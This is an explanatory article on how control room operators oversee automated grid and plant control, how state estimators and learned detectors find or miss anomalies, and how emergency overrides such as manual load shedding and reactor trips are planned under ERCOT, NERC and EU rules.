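# Human oversight of automated control in energy systems, and whether a planned emergency override can catch what the models miss

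## What do automated systems and human operators each do on a power grid?

Electric power grids and power plants run largely under automatic control. Relays disconnect faulty lines, governors adjust turbines, and software raises and lowers generator output throughout the day. A small team of control room operators is on shift to monitor the grid or plant and may issue commands to it. When the automation fails or does the wrong thing, their job is to step in, sometimes with an emergency override, which is a planned action an operator takes to stop, bypass or replace automatic control. An override helps only if operators catch what the automatic systems miss. Whether they can depends on the physics of the system, how fast each control acts, and what information the operators receive.

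### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, shows how closely supply matches demand. It is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US federal energy regulator, compares the grid to a tank of water in which generation flows in, customers' demand flows out, and frequency is the level. A connected grid shares one frequency, so if a large generator fails in Kentucky, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto. Large deviations make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades. Generators may also disconnect, which makes a power shortage worse.

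Voltage is roughly the pressure that drives current through equipment, and it varies much more from place to place than frequency does. It depends mostly on reactive power, which does no useful work itself but sustains the electric and magnetic fields that motors, transformers and power lines need. In an analogy FERC borrows, three people roll a heavy ball across a slope, and reactive power is like the effort of the one who keeps it from rolling downhill while the other two push it forward. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a shortage in a city has to be fixed nearby. Operators switch in capacitors to supply it, which raises voltage, or reactors to absorb it, which lowers voltage. Long lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so high voltage is often a problem when demand is low.

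Voltage that falls too low can damage motors and electronics and keep falling until it collapses, while voltage that climbs too high breaks down insulation. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, says motor and transformer windings are in danger at 110% of nominal voltage. Operators get uneasy well before that. One told PNNL researchers, "We don't like our 230 to go above 241 kV", which is about 5% over nominal. Excess voltage can also black out a whole grid. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the expert inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists fast voltage rises and cascading generator disconnections among the events that blacked out continental Spain and Portugal.

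### From a substation to the operator's screen

To measure the power flowing on a high-voltage line, instruments at the substation scale the line's current and voltage down to signals that a device can read. A remote terminal unit, a small computer on site, sends the readings to the control centre's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers measurements from remote equipment and sends commands back. Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator collects thousands of readings every few seconds.

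If the reading crosses a limit, a line of text appears in the alarm list. *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* (Kelly, 2024), a report for Australia's national science agency, gives this example: "ALPHA STATION LINE BETA 500 KV OVERLOAD 105 MVA LIMIT 100MVA". One such line is easy to read, but a major disturbance can produce hundreds or thousands of them, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). The operator then has to work out which ones matter.

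The same reading feeds the energy management system (EMS), the control room software that uses SCADA data to estimate the state of the grid, test it for weaknesses and raise alarms. Its state estimator uses a map of the network to find the grid state that best fits the readings, and flags readings that do not fit. It can also estimate the value a failed meter would have measured.

Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. The program removes one line, transformer or generator at a time and recalculates the flows. The analysis is based on a rule engineers call N-1, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of its most important single component. A run covering the western half of North America may test more than 9,000 such losses. The program marks a case "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to 95% of its normal rating, and "harmful" if it would load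 equipment above 100% or push voltages outside their limits. North American standards require an assessment every 30 minutes. Most utilities do one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the operator's role with an example from a synthetic training grid. Three lines join two substations. One line is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. The operator reasons that if either fails, the remaining line must carry 140%. The software calculates an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's estimate of 40%. The difference is presumably power that flows along other routes, since electricity spreads over every available path. The operator then acts before either line fails. When the program cannot solve a case, the operator treats it as a possible voltage collapse and usually phones an engineer,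 who has to judge whether the problem is in the grid or the model.

These tools sometimes fail. *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), by NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards, counted 88 reported losses of EMS functions in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, lines or customers. The decline may partly reflect a 2019 rule change, which seems to have led companies to stop reporting partial failures.

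### The layers of control, from fastest to slowest

| Layer | Usual speed | What it does | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fractions of a second to seconds | Disconnects equipment when a measured limit is crossed | Engineers choose the settings beforehand; operators restore equipment afterwards |
| Automatic frequency and voltage control | Fractions of a second to minutes | Adjusts generators and voltage equipment | Operators change targets, or dispatch generators by hand |
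| Defence plan | Seconds, once triggered | Disconnects customers or takes other preset actions to stop a collapse | Engineers design it beforehand |
| Operator action | Minutes | Switches equipment, changes generation, sheds load | Throughout |
| Planning | Hours to a year ahead | Schedules reserves and maintenance | Throughout |

Local devices protect the grid from faults. When a relay detects a fault, it opens a circuit breaker. Often it recloses the breaker after a short delay, because the cause, such as a branch, may have gone. If the fault remains, the relay opens the breaker again and leaves it open. If the fault has not cleared in time, backup relays also act, usually disconnecting a larger part of the grid.

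Frequency control begins with inertia, the momentum of heavy spinning turbines, which slows any change. Governors then adjust each turbine's power in proportion to the frequency error. Engineers call the ratio "droop":

change in output (as a share of rating) = − change in frequency (as a share of nominal) ÷ droop

With the typical droop of 5%, a 1% rise in frequency, to 60.6 hertz, makes a plant cut its output by 20% of its rating. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from an industry group, adds that controllers ignore errors smaller than about 17 or 36 thousandths of a hertz, so that plants don't constantly adjust their output. Voltage regulators do a similar job for reactive power. Over the following minutes, automatic generation control, a program in the control centre, changes the output of many plants to return frequency and cross-border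 flows to their scheduled values.

If frequency keeps falling anyway, the defence plan disconnects blocks of customers automatically. This is load shedding, which operators can also order by hand.

Operators first switch capacitors, reactors or lines and adjust voltage targets, which costs no money. Next they change which generators run. Load shedding comes last, but operators do consider it an option. Anderson and colleagues sum up the operator's attitude, in contrast to the engineer's, as "Customer load is just a tool." After losing a component, operators generally have 30 minutes to get the grid back to a state in which it could survive the next loss. They usually have 15 minutes for limits whose breach could set off a cascade or break up the grid.

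Accounts differ on how automated the grid is. Anderson and colleagues say there is little automation and that people perform most control actions, largely by talking to one another. Marot, Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work for the French and Dutch grid operators, list generation dispatch, the reclosing of lines and security assessment among the jobs that machines have taken over, in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (2022). They agree that people still do the switching, study planned outages and handle emergencies. The accounts differ mostly because they count different things. Machines make the continuous small adjustments and handle everything in the first seconds of a disturbance, while people make most of the separate decisions that follow. FERC notes that stability problems can develop in milliseconds to minutes, so a person on shift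 can hope to stop only the slower ones.

### A shift in the control room

Three to five dispatchers typically work a 12-hour shift, rotating between days and nights and overlapping at the handover, according to *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021). One mid-sized American control room has a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator, who face a wall-sized diagram of the grid. Most operators in the United States previously worked on line and substation crews or ran reactors and electrical plant aboard naval vessels, and few have an engineer's training in mathematical modelling.

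Operators watch frequency, voltages, flows, breaker positions, alarms and contingency analysis results, often while writing switching orders, running assessments and answering the phone. They also make simple checks, such as whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it, or whether the breaker is open on a line that shows zero flow. These are rough versions of what the state estimator does, with the advantage that they don't depend on it.

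Much of an operator's job is talking by phone with power plants, neighbouring grids, field crews and the reliability coordinator, who oversees a whole region and can direct the others to act. Better software would probably not end these calls. Guttromson, Schur and colleagues (2007) argued in *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Grid Operations* that even with complete data in every control room, operators would still have reason to call each other, because they need to know what the others are doing as well as the physical state of the grid. During a violent storm in Ohio in June 2022, the coordinator and local operators stayed on the phone to check equipment ratings and compare configurations before taking any control action.

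Field crews supply a different kind of information. Two transformers of the same rating are identical in an engineer's model, but a crew member standing next to them may know that one hums differently, runs hotter or has a stiff crank handle. Some transformers have a gauge with a second needle that stays at the highest temperature reached since someone last reset it. The control room also receives information from weather services and security monitoring separately from the EMS.

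Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that an operator may go a whole career without performing certain high-impact tasks but must still stay competent at them.

### Three different things called "the model"

"The model missed a problem" can mean any of three things, and which one it means affects what a person could catch.

The state estimator and contingency analysis run on a physical model of the network, which records the lines, transformers and breakers and their electrical properties. A wrong breaker position or line property in the model makes their results wrong. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that such errors cause false alarms or, worse, hide a condition that needs action. Even with a correct model, contingency analysis normally calculates only the settled state after a loss and assumes that the grid reaches that state safely, so it can miss violent swings on the way. It also tests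 only the losses on its list, and generally does not go on to remove the equipment that would trip next.

Grid operators depend daily on statistical and machine-learned models, which work from past data, to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. The six system operators surveyed in the G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future* all reported growing difficulty with these forecasts, partly because rooftop solar panels hide demand from the grid's meters. Anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when measurements differ from expected behaviour by more than a threshold, may also rely on such models. The models are weak in situations unlike their training data, and these are common on a grid because every switching operation changes the network's layout. Anderson and colleagues gave this as the reason that few if any machine-learned contingency tools had reached control rooms by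 August 2024. Kelly describes a prototype trained on the Australian operator's alarm records to group alarms into incidents, a more modest task than judging what the grid will survive.

Protection logic applies a fixed rule that opens a breaker when a measured quantity stays beyond a set limit for a set time. The rule does not account for conditions across the wider grid, so a relay can work exactly as set and still make matters worse. When it disconnects a line, the flow shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn.

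Contingency studies can also omit the actions of automatic schemes. Some schemes act when voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. If voltage dips for that long and then recovers, the scheme operates, but a study based only on the settled voltage leaves its action out.

### Four steps to catching an anomaly

An anomaly is an abnormal or unsafe state of the equipment, data or software. Suppose a breaker has opened but its signal still reads "closed". The zero flow on the line reveals the fault, but someone must notice that the two readings conflict, perhaps while a hundred other alarms are arriving. The response must also suit the fault. Correcting the breaker's status in the model and sending a crew would help, whereas switching other equipment based on the false reading could do harm. All of this must happen before the next failure, because the grid is weaker than its operators believe.

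Psychologists' accounts of the job cover the middle of this sequence best. Andersen and colleagues follow the standard practice of dividing situation awareness into perceiving information, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Kelly divides the work into making sense of data, deciding and acting. Both accounts start from information that has already arrived, so neither covers a fault that leaves no trace on any display, gauge or phone line.

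Operators can run out of time even when every other step goes well. If contingency analysis runs only every five minutes, a danger that nothing else reveals may go undetected for almost five minutes. If the limit involved allows fifteen minutes to respond, almost a third of that time may pass before anyone could notice the problem.

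## Which anomalies does automated detection catch, and which does it miss?

The simplest automatic check compares a reading with a fixed limit. It catches an overloaded line or a voltage that has climbed too high, if the meter is right. It won't catch a meter that reads 100 MW when the line carries 130 MW, or a transformer that runs slightly hotter every week but stays within its rating. Finding these anomalies requires other comparisons. State estimators compare readings with each other, while learned detectors mostly compare them with past behaviour.

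### How a state estimator finds a bad reading

A state estimator can check meters because a grid has more of them than it strictly needs. Several readings usually bear on the same quantity, as with the power entering and leaving a substation. To find the best fit, the estimator calculates a residual for each meter, the gap between the actual reading and what the meter would read if a given grid state were true. It picks the state that makes this sum as small as possible:

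J = sum over all meters of (residual ÷ standard error)²

Dividing by the standard error, the typical size of a meter's random error, gives precise meters more weight.

Suppose three meters measure the power on one line, each with a standard error of 2 MW, and they read 100, 101 and 130 MW. The best fit is the average, 110.3 MW, which leaves residuals of −10.3, −9.3 and +19.7 MW. J is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by the squared standard error, and comes to about 145. If the meters had only their ordinary random errors, J would follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom (three readings minus one unknown). It would then exceed 6 only one time in twenty, so a value of 145 means that at least one reading is bad.

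To find the bad reading, the software divides each residual by its expected spread, which gives a normalised residual. That spread is smaller than the meter's standard error, because every meter pulls the estimate towards itself. In this example it is √(4 − 4/3), or 1.63 MW, and the three meters score 6.3, 5.7 and 12.0. The two good meters also score high because the bad reading has pulled the estimate away from them, an effect engineers call smearing. The software therefore removes only the reading with the highest score, estimates again, and repeats until no score exceeds a threshold. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) sets out this procedure. On the second pass the estimate is 100.5 MW and J is about 0.1, well under the new limit of 3.8.

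The chi-square test gets less sensitive to a single bad meter as the network grows. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a manual page for its utility software, gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom, for which the limit works out at about 553. Healthy readings would give a total of about 500, and a bad reading adds roughly the square of its normalised residual. A meter with a normalised residual of 7 therefore adds only 49 and will usually pass, though the normalised residual test would catch it easily. According to the review *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (2023), research has not established which test is better when several readings are wrong at once.

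### Errors that leave no residual

Now suppose the line has only the meter that reads 130. The best fit to one reading is that reading, so the estimate is 130 MW, the residual is zero and the error passes. A reading of 500 would also pass. Engineers call such a meter a critical measurement, and *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) notes that a residual test cannot show whether it is faulty.

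With two meters reading 100 and 130 MW, the software detects an error. But its estimate is 115 MW and both meters score 10.6, so it can't identify which one is wrong. A call to the substation might show which it is.

More meters don't help if they are wrong in the same way. Suppose two of the three read 130 MW and the one good meter reads 100. The estimate is 120 MW, and the good meter gets the highest score, 12.2, so the software throws it out. The two remaining meters then agree perfectly, though both are wrong. *Enhanced Robustness of State Estimator to Bad Data Processing* lists errors that agree with each other, along with smearing and bad critical measurements, among the cases where the standard test may fail.

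Errors in the network model can escape the test too. If the model shows a line in service that has actually tripped, the correct readings around it may conflict with the model in a consistent way that hides the mistake. Extreme weather can also make the model wrong by changing a line's electrical properties. Some readings influence the estimate so strongly, because of their location in the network or their assigned weight, that their residuals stay small even when they are badly wrong. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* describes these problems and also deliberate attacks, in which someone who can change several readings so that they still fit the network model shifts the estimate without setting off the test. How well an attack works depends on how many meters the attacker controls and how much they know about the grid.

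All of this assumes the state estimator is running. Companies reported 220 energy management system (EMS) failures to NERC for 2018 to 2020. The most common kind, with 103 failures, was the loss of the state estimator or contingency analysis.

### Learned detectors, step by step

A learned detector doesn't need a model of the network, because it learns from data collected during normal operation. Engineers use normal data partly because labelled examples of grid faults are scarce and costly, as *Unsupervised Detection of Spatiotemporal Anomalies in PMU Data Using Transformer-Based BiGAN* (2025) points out. The detector learns either to predict the next readings or to compress and reconstruct the current ones. It computes a score from the difference between its output and the actual readings, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that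 only a small share of normal readings would exceed it. In principle, such a detector can catch a fault that nobody has seen before.

Each of these steps can fail. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart using five published detectors and recordings from three industrial testbeds, two of them water systems. Their results come from small test plants with staged attacks, but grid detectors work in the same way.

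The training data can go out of date. On the water treatment testbed, the researchers set a threshold so that 1% of the normal training readings exceeded it. In the later recording, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings, and the fifth flagged 1.3%.

One remedy is to keep updating the detector's baseline for normal readings, but a long anomaly can then become part of that baseline. In one recording, some detectors that kept updating partly absorbed a ten-hour attack. Shi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.751 with no updating, 0.759 with constant updating, and 0.809 when they updated only the detectors whose baseline appeared to be out of date. However, they chose those detectors using the whole recording, which a control room wouldn't have yet.

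Predicting normal data more accurately doesn't necessarily make a detector better at finding attacks. In one test, researchers cut a detector's error in predicting normal data by 27%. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks attacks above normal readings, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated its baseline and rose to 0.593 when they kept the old one.

Finally, a detector's threshold may be wrong even if its scores are good. One of the detectors that flagged 80% of normal readings still ranked attack readings above normal ones fairly well. When the researchers let its threshold follow recent scores, it flagged 3.3% of normal readings and 71% of attack readings. Another detector on the same recording ranked attacks no better than chance, whichever baseline they used, so changing its threshold would not have helped.

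### False alarms add up

How sensitive a detector can be depends on the rate of false alarms that a control room will tolerate. A rate that looks tiny in a research paper can produce many alarms in practice. A detector that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings, it raises about 1.4 false alarms a day, which is probably fine. But a grid company might want a detector on each of 200 transformers, and together they would raise 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. If a detector also catches the day's only real anomaly, one alarm in 289 is real.

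For the total to fall to three a day, each detector could raise a false alarm only about once in 96,000 decisions. If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold has to rise from about 3.1 standard deviations to 4.3, so an anomaly must be more than a third larger to trigger an alarm. This calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, which is optimistic. Detectors on the same grid react to the same storms and switching operations, so a control room might have quiet days and then get hundreds of alarms at once.

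Software can detect small, lasting shifts sooner by combining evidence from successive readings. A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total gets large enough. Suppose a reading shifts by one standard deviation and stays there. A test that checks each reading separately, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, takes about 55 readings on average to detect the shift. A cumulative-sum test with about the same false-alarm rate takes around ten.

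Automated detectors still trade speed against false alarms. *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026), which uses a cumulative-sum test to spot failed lines and generators from public market data, criticises earlier work on outage detection for paying too little attention to either. Delays can be long when false alarms must be very rare. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) describes a detector of lasting shifts in electricity demand. In New England it raised only 11 alarms over nine test years, and 8 of them dated a change to within days of a known event, such as an ice storm or a blizzard. On the grid run by PJM, a large operator in the eastern United States, it detected the drop in demand of about 3.9 gigawatts in March 2020. It dated the drop to 9 March but raised the alarm on 5 April. That could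 help someone who schedules reserves, but not an operator who has fifteen minutes to respond.

### The same detectors on a simulator and on a real plant

Researchers test most detectors on simulators or a few public datasets. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a well-known chemical plant simulation with 53 measured channels and on records from a real liquid sodium test loop with 143 channels. The study altered recordings of normal operation to resemble attacks. In the main test, the changes were often far from normal operation but stayed within each channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

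Each detector was allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of normal readings. With a decision every 30 seconds, that is about three false alarms a day. At 1%, a common figure in research, it would be 29. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged, for the seven disturbances that Blakely could apply to both processes. The statistical detectors include principal component analysis, which learns how readings normally vary together. There are two neural-network detectors.

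| Disturbance | Statistical, simulator | Statistical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False oscillation in flow readings | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
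| Sensor growing noisier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Old readings replayed as live | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did much worse on the real plant than on the other process. The statistical detectors did about as well on both, except on the flow oscillation, where they went from catching all of it to catching almost none on the real plant. No detector caught the replayed readings on either process, presumably because they are genuine readings from an earlier time and look normal.

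Some of the low detection rates are less bad than they seem, because they measure the share of altered readings flagged, and an operator needs only one alarm. A detector that flags one in ten altered readings at random would take about five minutes on average to raise its first alarm. One that flags one in a hundred would take most of an hour.

The high numbers overstate performance for a different reason. The table picks the best detector separately for each disturbance, but operators don't know in advance which disturbance they will get. One statistical detector measures how fast readings change. It did no better than chance on the real plant when related readings all shifted by a constant amount, because such a shift leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. When a sensor froze at a false value, this detector rated it *less* suspicious than a healthy one, because a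 frozen sensor has no noise. Principal component analysis separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. Operators would therefore want several detectors that measure different things, though each would add its own false alarms.

The drift result may not apply to very slow drift. In the main test, Blakely let sensors drift at rates up to the fastest change seen in normal operation. Real drift can be far slower, and *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks* (2026) warns that it may be too slow to trigger any alarm yet still degrade control over time.

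It is unclear how far these results carry over to a power grid. The simulated and real processes differ in many ways, so the study can't show that simulation itself caused the gap in scores. The gap is consistent with an earlier comparison of thirty methods, cited by Blakely, in which scores on real pilot plants were also far below those usually published for the same simulator. The test was also easy in some respects. The detectors were trained on data from the same period they were tested on, so their baseline for normal operation couldn't go out of date. The real plant was running steadily, with no startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble, in 96.4% of its 2,796 recorded segments. Blakely expects neural detectors to do relatively better in a plant that changes state often, but couldn't test this with the available data.

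### Falsified signals at a research reactor

In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on data from PUR-1, Purdue University's small research reactor. The data included startups, shutdowns and emergency shutdowns (scrams). They trained a neural network on normal operation to predict the neutron count, which tracks the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. They fed it falsified signals that made the reactor appear to be shutting down while it was still at high power. The detector averaged its prediction errors over 5 seconds to detect large deviations quickly, and over 60 seconds to detect subtle ones.

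The detector classified about 93% of readings correctly in the falsified sets and caught about 81% of the falsified readings. It mostly missed those at the start of each falsification, before the false power level began to drop. Once the level dropped, it detected the falsification every time. In normal operation, fast power changes and real scrams, it flagged under 1% of readings. These are good results, but that rate applies to every second of operation. At the measured 0.8%, an average run of about an hour and a half would have some 46 wrongly flagged seconds, though many of these might belong to the same few alarms.

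Dahm and colleagues argue that false data close enough to the truth to escape detection would do no harm. That is true only if the detector reacts to deviations smaller than those that cause damage, and somebody has to establish this for each plant and signal. Even in the hardest test, with five falsified signals, their detector also received genuine signals showing whether the control rods were moving, and these contradicted the false ones. A real defender might not have that advantage.

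### Why extreme events are the hardest

The Purdue detector handled real scrams well, probably because its normal data came from 33 reactor runs with many startups and shutdowns. A learned detector may be able to handle a fast or violent event if its training data included similar ones. But grid emergencies are rare, and each may combine a network layout and weather that have never occurred together before. A company might have years of data without a single example of its grid close to collapse.

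Emergencies also tend to produce many bad readings at once, and detectors work best when most of the data is sound. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) reports that a learned state estimator's errors grew considerably when researchers corrupted 10% to 50% of its inputs on a simulated network. The errors stayed low when a statistical filter corrected the inputs first, so filtering can help, at least in simulation and as long as the filter can tell which inputs are bad.

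Anomalies may be difficult to detect when equipment is failing. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) points out that a remote terminal unit that loses communication may record a false zero. This is worse than no reading, because the estimator treats the zero as a measurement. The effect was stronger in larger simulated grids. During a storm, zero may also be the correct reading, because the line has tripped.

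Engineers set detection thresholds to keep false alarms tolerable on ordinary days, but in a major disturbance almost everything can exceed them. PSI, a software company that developed a control room detector with the energy company E.ON, says users can switch it off during a major grid fault to avoid unnecessary messages. This is reasonable, since operators already have plenty of alarms then, but the detector may be off when there is a second, less visible fault.

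During a major disturbance, operators need to know which of several hundred abnormal readings are false, and current detectors are bad at identifying them. Operators rarely need a detector to recognize the disturbance itself, because falling frequency and opening breakers make it obvious.

### Alarms that nobody can interpret

When a detector misses an anomaly, operators have no reason to look for it unless something else reveals the problem. An alarm that nobody can interpret is a different failure, because operators know something is unusual but not what to do about it. PSI's detector shows a green, yellow or red light and marks the location on a map, so a field crew at least knows where to go. Staff then have to work out whether a sensor is defective, someone entered a wrong value during an upgrade, someone tampered with the equipment, or an unusual event such as a solar eclipse put the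 grid in a strange state. Each calls for a different response. More sensitive detectors would miss fewer anomalies but give staff more alarms to interpret.

Dahm and colleagues calculated how much each signal had contributed to an alarm and wrote rules about which signals should agree, such as a control rod's position and the signal that shows whether it is moving. No real scram (emergency shutdown) broke these rules. Every flagged reading broke a rule when the researchers falsified only the neutron count, but only about a quarter did when they also falsified its rate of change to match. The rules depended on detailed knowledge of one small reactor. The test data included no failed sensors, so the study doesn't show whether the rules can be used to distinguish a broken instrument from a falsified signal.

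In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) asked 19 researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants whether they had any way to tell a fault from an attack, and 18 had none. The paper shows pressure readings from a water testbed during a staged leak attack and during a similar fault, which a statistical detector can't distinguish. Operators who mistake a broken sensor for an attack may shut the plant down for hours unnecessarily. If they make the opposite mistake, they may send a maintenance crew and keep the plant running during an attack.

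Ahmed and colleagues suggest using timing to tell faults from attacks, since faults tend to be abrupt and brief while attackers need time to do serious damage. But a fault such as a slowly drifting sensor can last for months, and an attacker can imitate a fault. Their suggestion to check the data network as well seems more promising, because if someone altered a reading on its way to the control room, the network traffic may show signs of interference that a broken sensor would not produce.

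## How is an emergency override planned, and how long does it have?

When nobody can interpret an alarm, the operator may have to act before anyone finds the cause. Engineers and operators plan emergency overrides for such situations. They have to decide what triggers the override, who may order it, how the command reaches the equipment, what the equipment does, what safe state should result and how to return to normal operation.

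### The parts of an override

The table breaks four overrides into these parts. The first three come from the control room manuals of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. ERCOT (2026) covers load shedding, ERCOT (2025) covers automatic generation control (AGC), and ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) covers switching. The fourth is the manual trip, or emergency shutdown, of a typical pressurised water reactor.

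| Part | Shedding load by hand | Suspending AGC | Bypassing a series capacitor | Tripping a reactor by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reserves or frequency too low | AGC has stopped or is harming the grid | Alarm for a possible damaging oscillation | A safety limit passed with no automatic trip, or the operator's judgement |
| Authority | Grid operator on shift | Grid operator on shift | Grid operator on shift | Licensed reactor operator on shift |
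| Command path | Hotline call to utilities, which open breakers | Call to a company that runs power plants | Call to the capacitor's owner | Switch that opens the trip breakers |
| Action | Customers lose power in 100 MW blocks | The company's plants take over frequency control | Current flows around the capacitor | Control rods fall into the core |
| Safe state | Enough reserves for the next failure | Steady frequency under coarser control | No risk of the oscillation, but less line capacity | No chain reaction, with cooling still running |
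| Return to normal | Customers first, then other emergency measures | AGC works again and the company stands down | New study, then capacitor back in service | Staff find the cause before restarting |

In manual load shedding, ERCOT's operator decides the total to cut, and each utility must cut a share based on its historic peak demand. The utilities choose which circuits to disconnect, and ERCOT doesn't oversee their outage plans, according to ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026). The person who orders the cut may therefore not know which neighbourhoods will lose power.

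To replace AGC, the operator looks for a company whose plants can change output far enough and fast enough in the direction demand is heading. The operator phones the company and tells it to hold frequency constant, then ticks a box that switches AGC to monitoring only. If the company's plants near their limits, the operator orders other plants to help. AGC also suspends itself if frequency falls to 59.5 hertz and stays off until someone resets it, even after frequency recovers.

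ERCOT has a similar override for the software that sets each plant's output target. If bad input data makes the software's results wrong, the operator can activate emergency targets, which block those results from reaching the plants. The emergency targets activate automatically if the software produces no new solution for 425 seconds, about seven minutes. That timer can catch software that has stopped, but a person has to notice if it is still running and giving wrong answers.

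Switching a series capacitor is a slower override. These devices let a long line carry more power, but they can resonate with a nearby generator at a frequency below 60 hertz and damage its turbine shaft. ERCOT's software counts how many more line outages would expose a generator to this. It gives a warning at three and an alarm at two or fewer. After an alarm, the operator studies how the grid would behave with the capacitor bypassed and limits any flows that would become too high. The operator then phones the owner with the switching instruction, has them repeat it back, and confirms they have it right.

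A generator may stay in the alarm condition for eight hours, which leaves time to ask whether any lines under repair could return to service. If they can't, and the capacitor won't bypass, the operator can have a line opened. The software doesn't consider whether the generator is due to be running, so ERCOT tells operators to allow for this themselves.

A manual reactor trip has the shortest path of the four. The operator turns a switch, breakers cut power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. This stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produces heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the plant stays safe only if cooling continues. A trip that protects the plant also takes a large generator off the grid, which may make a grid emergency worse.

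An override can also fail because other automation works against it. If an operator orders one plant to cut output, automatic frequency control may raise output at others. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), which sets the EU's emergency rules for electricity, requires transmission operators to adapt their automatic frequency control so that it doesn't interfere with such orders. Several control rooms could also correct the same error. The regulation therefore has transmission operators appoint one of themselves as "frequency leader" during restoration after a large frequency deviation. The others stop activating reserves by hand on their own initiative, and the leader decides how everyone's automatic control should run until conditions return to normal.

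### Who may order an override

In North America, operators have a duty to act as well as the power to do so. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires transmission operators to keep their part of the grid reliable, either by acting themselves or by instructing others. Power plants and distribution companies must comply unless an instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, and they must tell the operator if they can't comply.

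TOP-001-6 also gives control room staff authority over planned outages of their own monitoring and control equipment, so they can refuse to let technicians take a data link out of service at a bad time. When two sources give different operating limits, operators must use the stricter limit. A related standard covers reliability coordinators, and NERC puts a coordinator's failure to act in its most severe class of violation.

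ERCOT's operators may disconnect customers "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel". They may also reorder, skip or add steps in their procedures if the situation calls for it.

A second North American standard, EOP-011-4, covers emergency plans. It requires transmission operators to be able to shed load by hand fast enough for the emergency, and to minimise overlap with the circuits used for automatic load shedding. Otherwise, operators might disconnect the same customers by hand and leave the automatic scheme with less load to shed. The plans must also protect the gas facilities that supply power plants, because cutting power to a gas compressor to save a few megawatts may leave a power plant without fuel. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) cites an inquiry's finding that gas fuel problems were the second largest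 cause of generator outages in the February 2021 winter storm.

The training standard, PER-005-2, requires each company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and check that its staff can perform them, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues. When FERC approved it, the standard also required some companies to provide emergency training on simulators.

The European rules are similar, but they put more emphasis on explaining a decision afterwards. Each transmission operator must have a defence plan that combines automatic schemes with procedures for staff. Staff must use a procedure when the grid is in an emergency state and no ordinary remedies are left, or when a security analysis shows that one is needed. After disconnecting customers by hand, the transmission operator has 30 days to report to the regulator why it did so and what happened. In exceptional cases, it may disconnect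 a line to a neighbouring country without consulting the neighbour if this is necessary to protect people or equipment, but it must also prepare a report on that decision.

### ERCOT's emergency levels

ERCOT has three levels of energy emergency, which depend mainly on reserves. According to ERCOT's slides from June 2026, only capacity that can respond immediately to stop a fall in frequency counts toward these reserves. A level's reserve trigger applies if reserves fall below its threshold and operators don't expect them to recover within 30 minutes without that level's measures.

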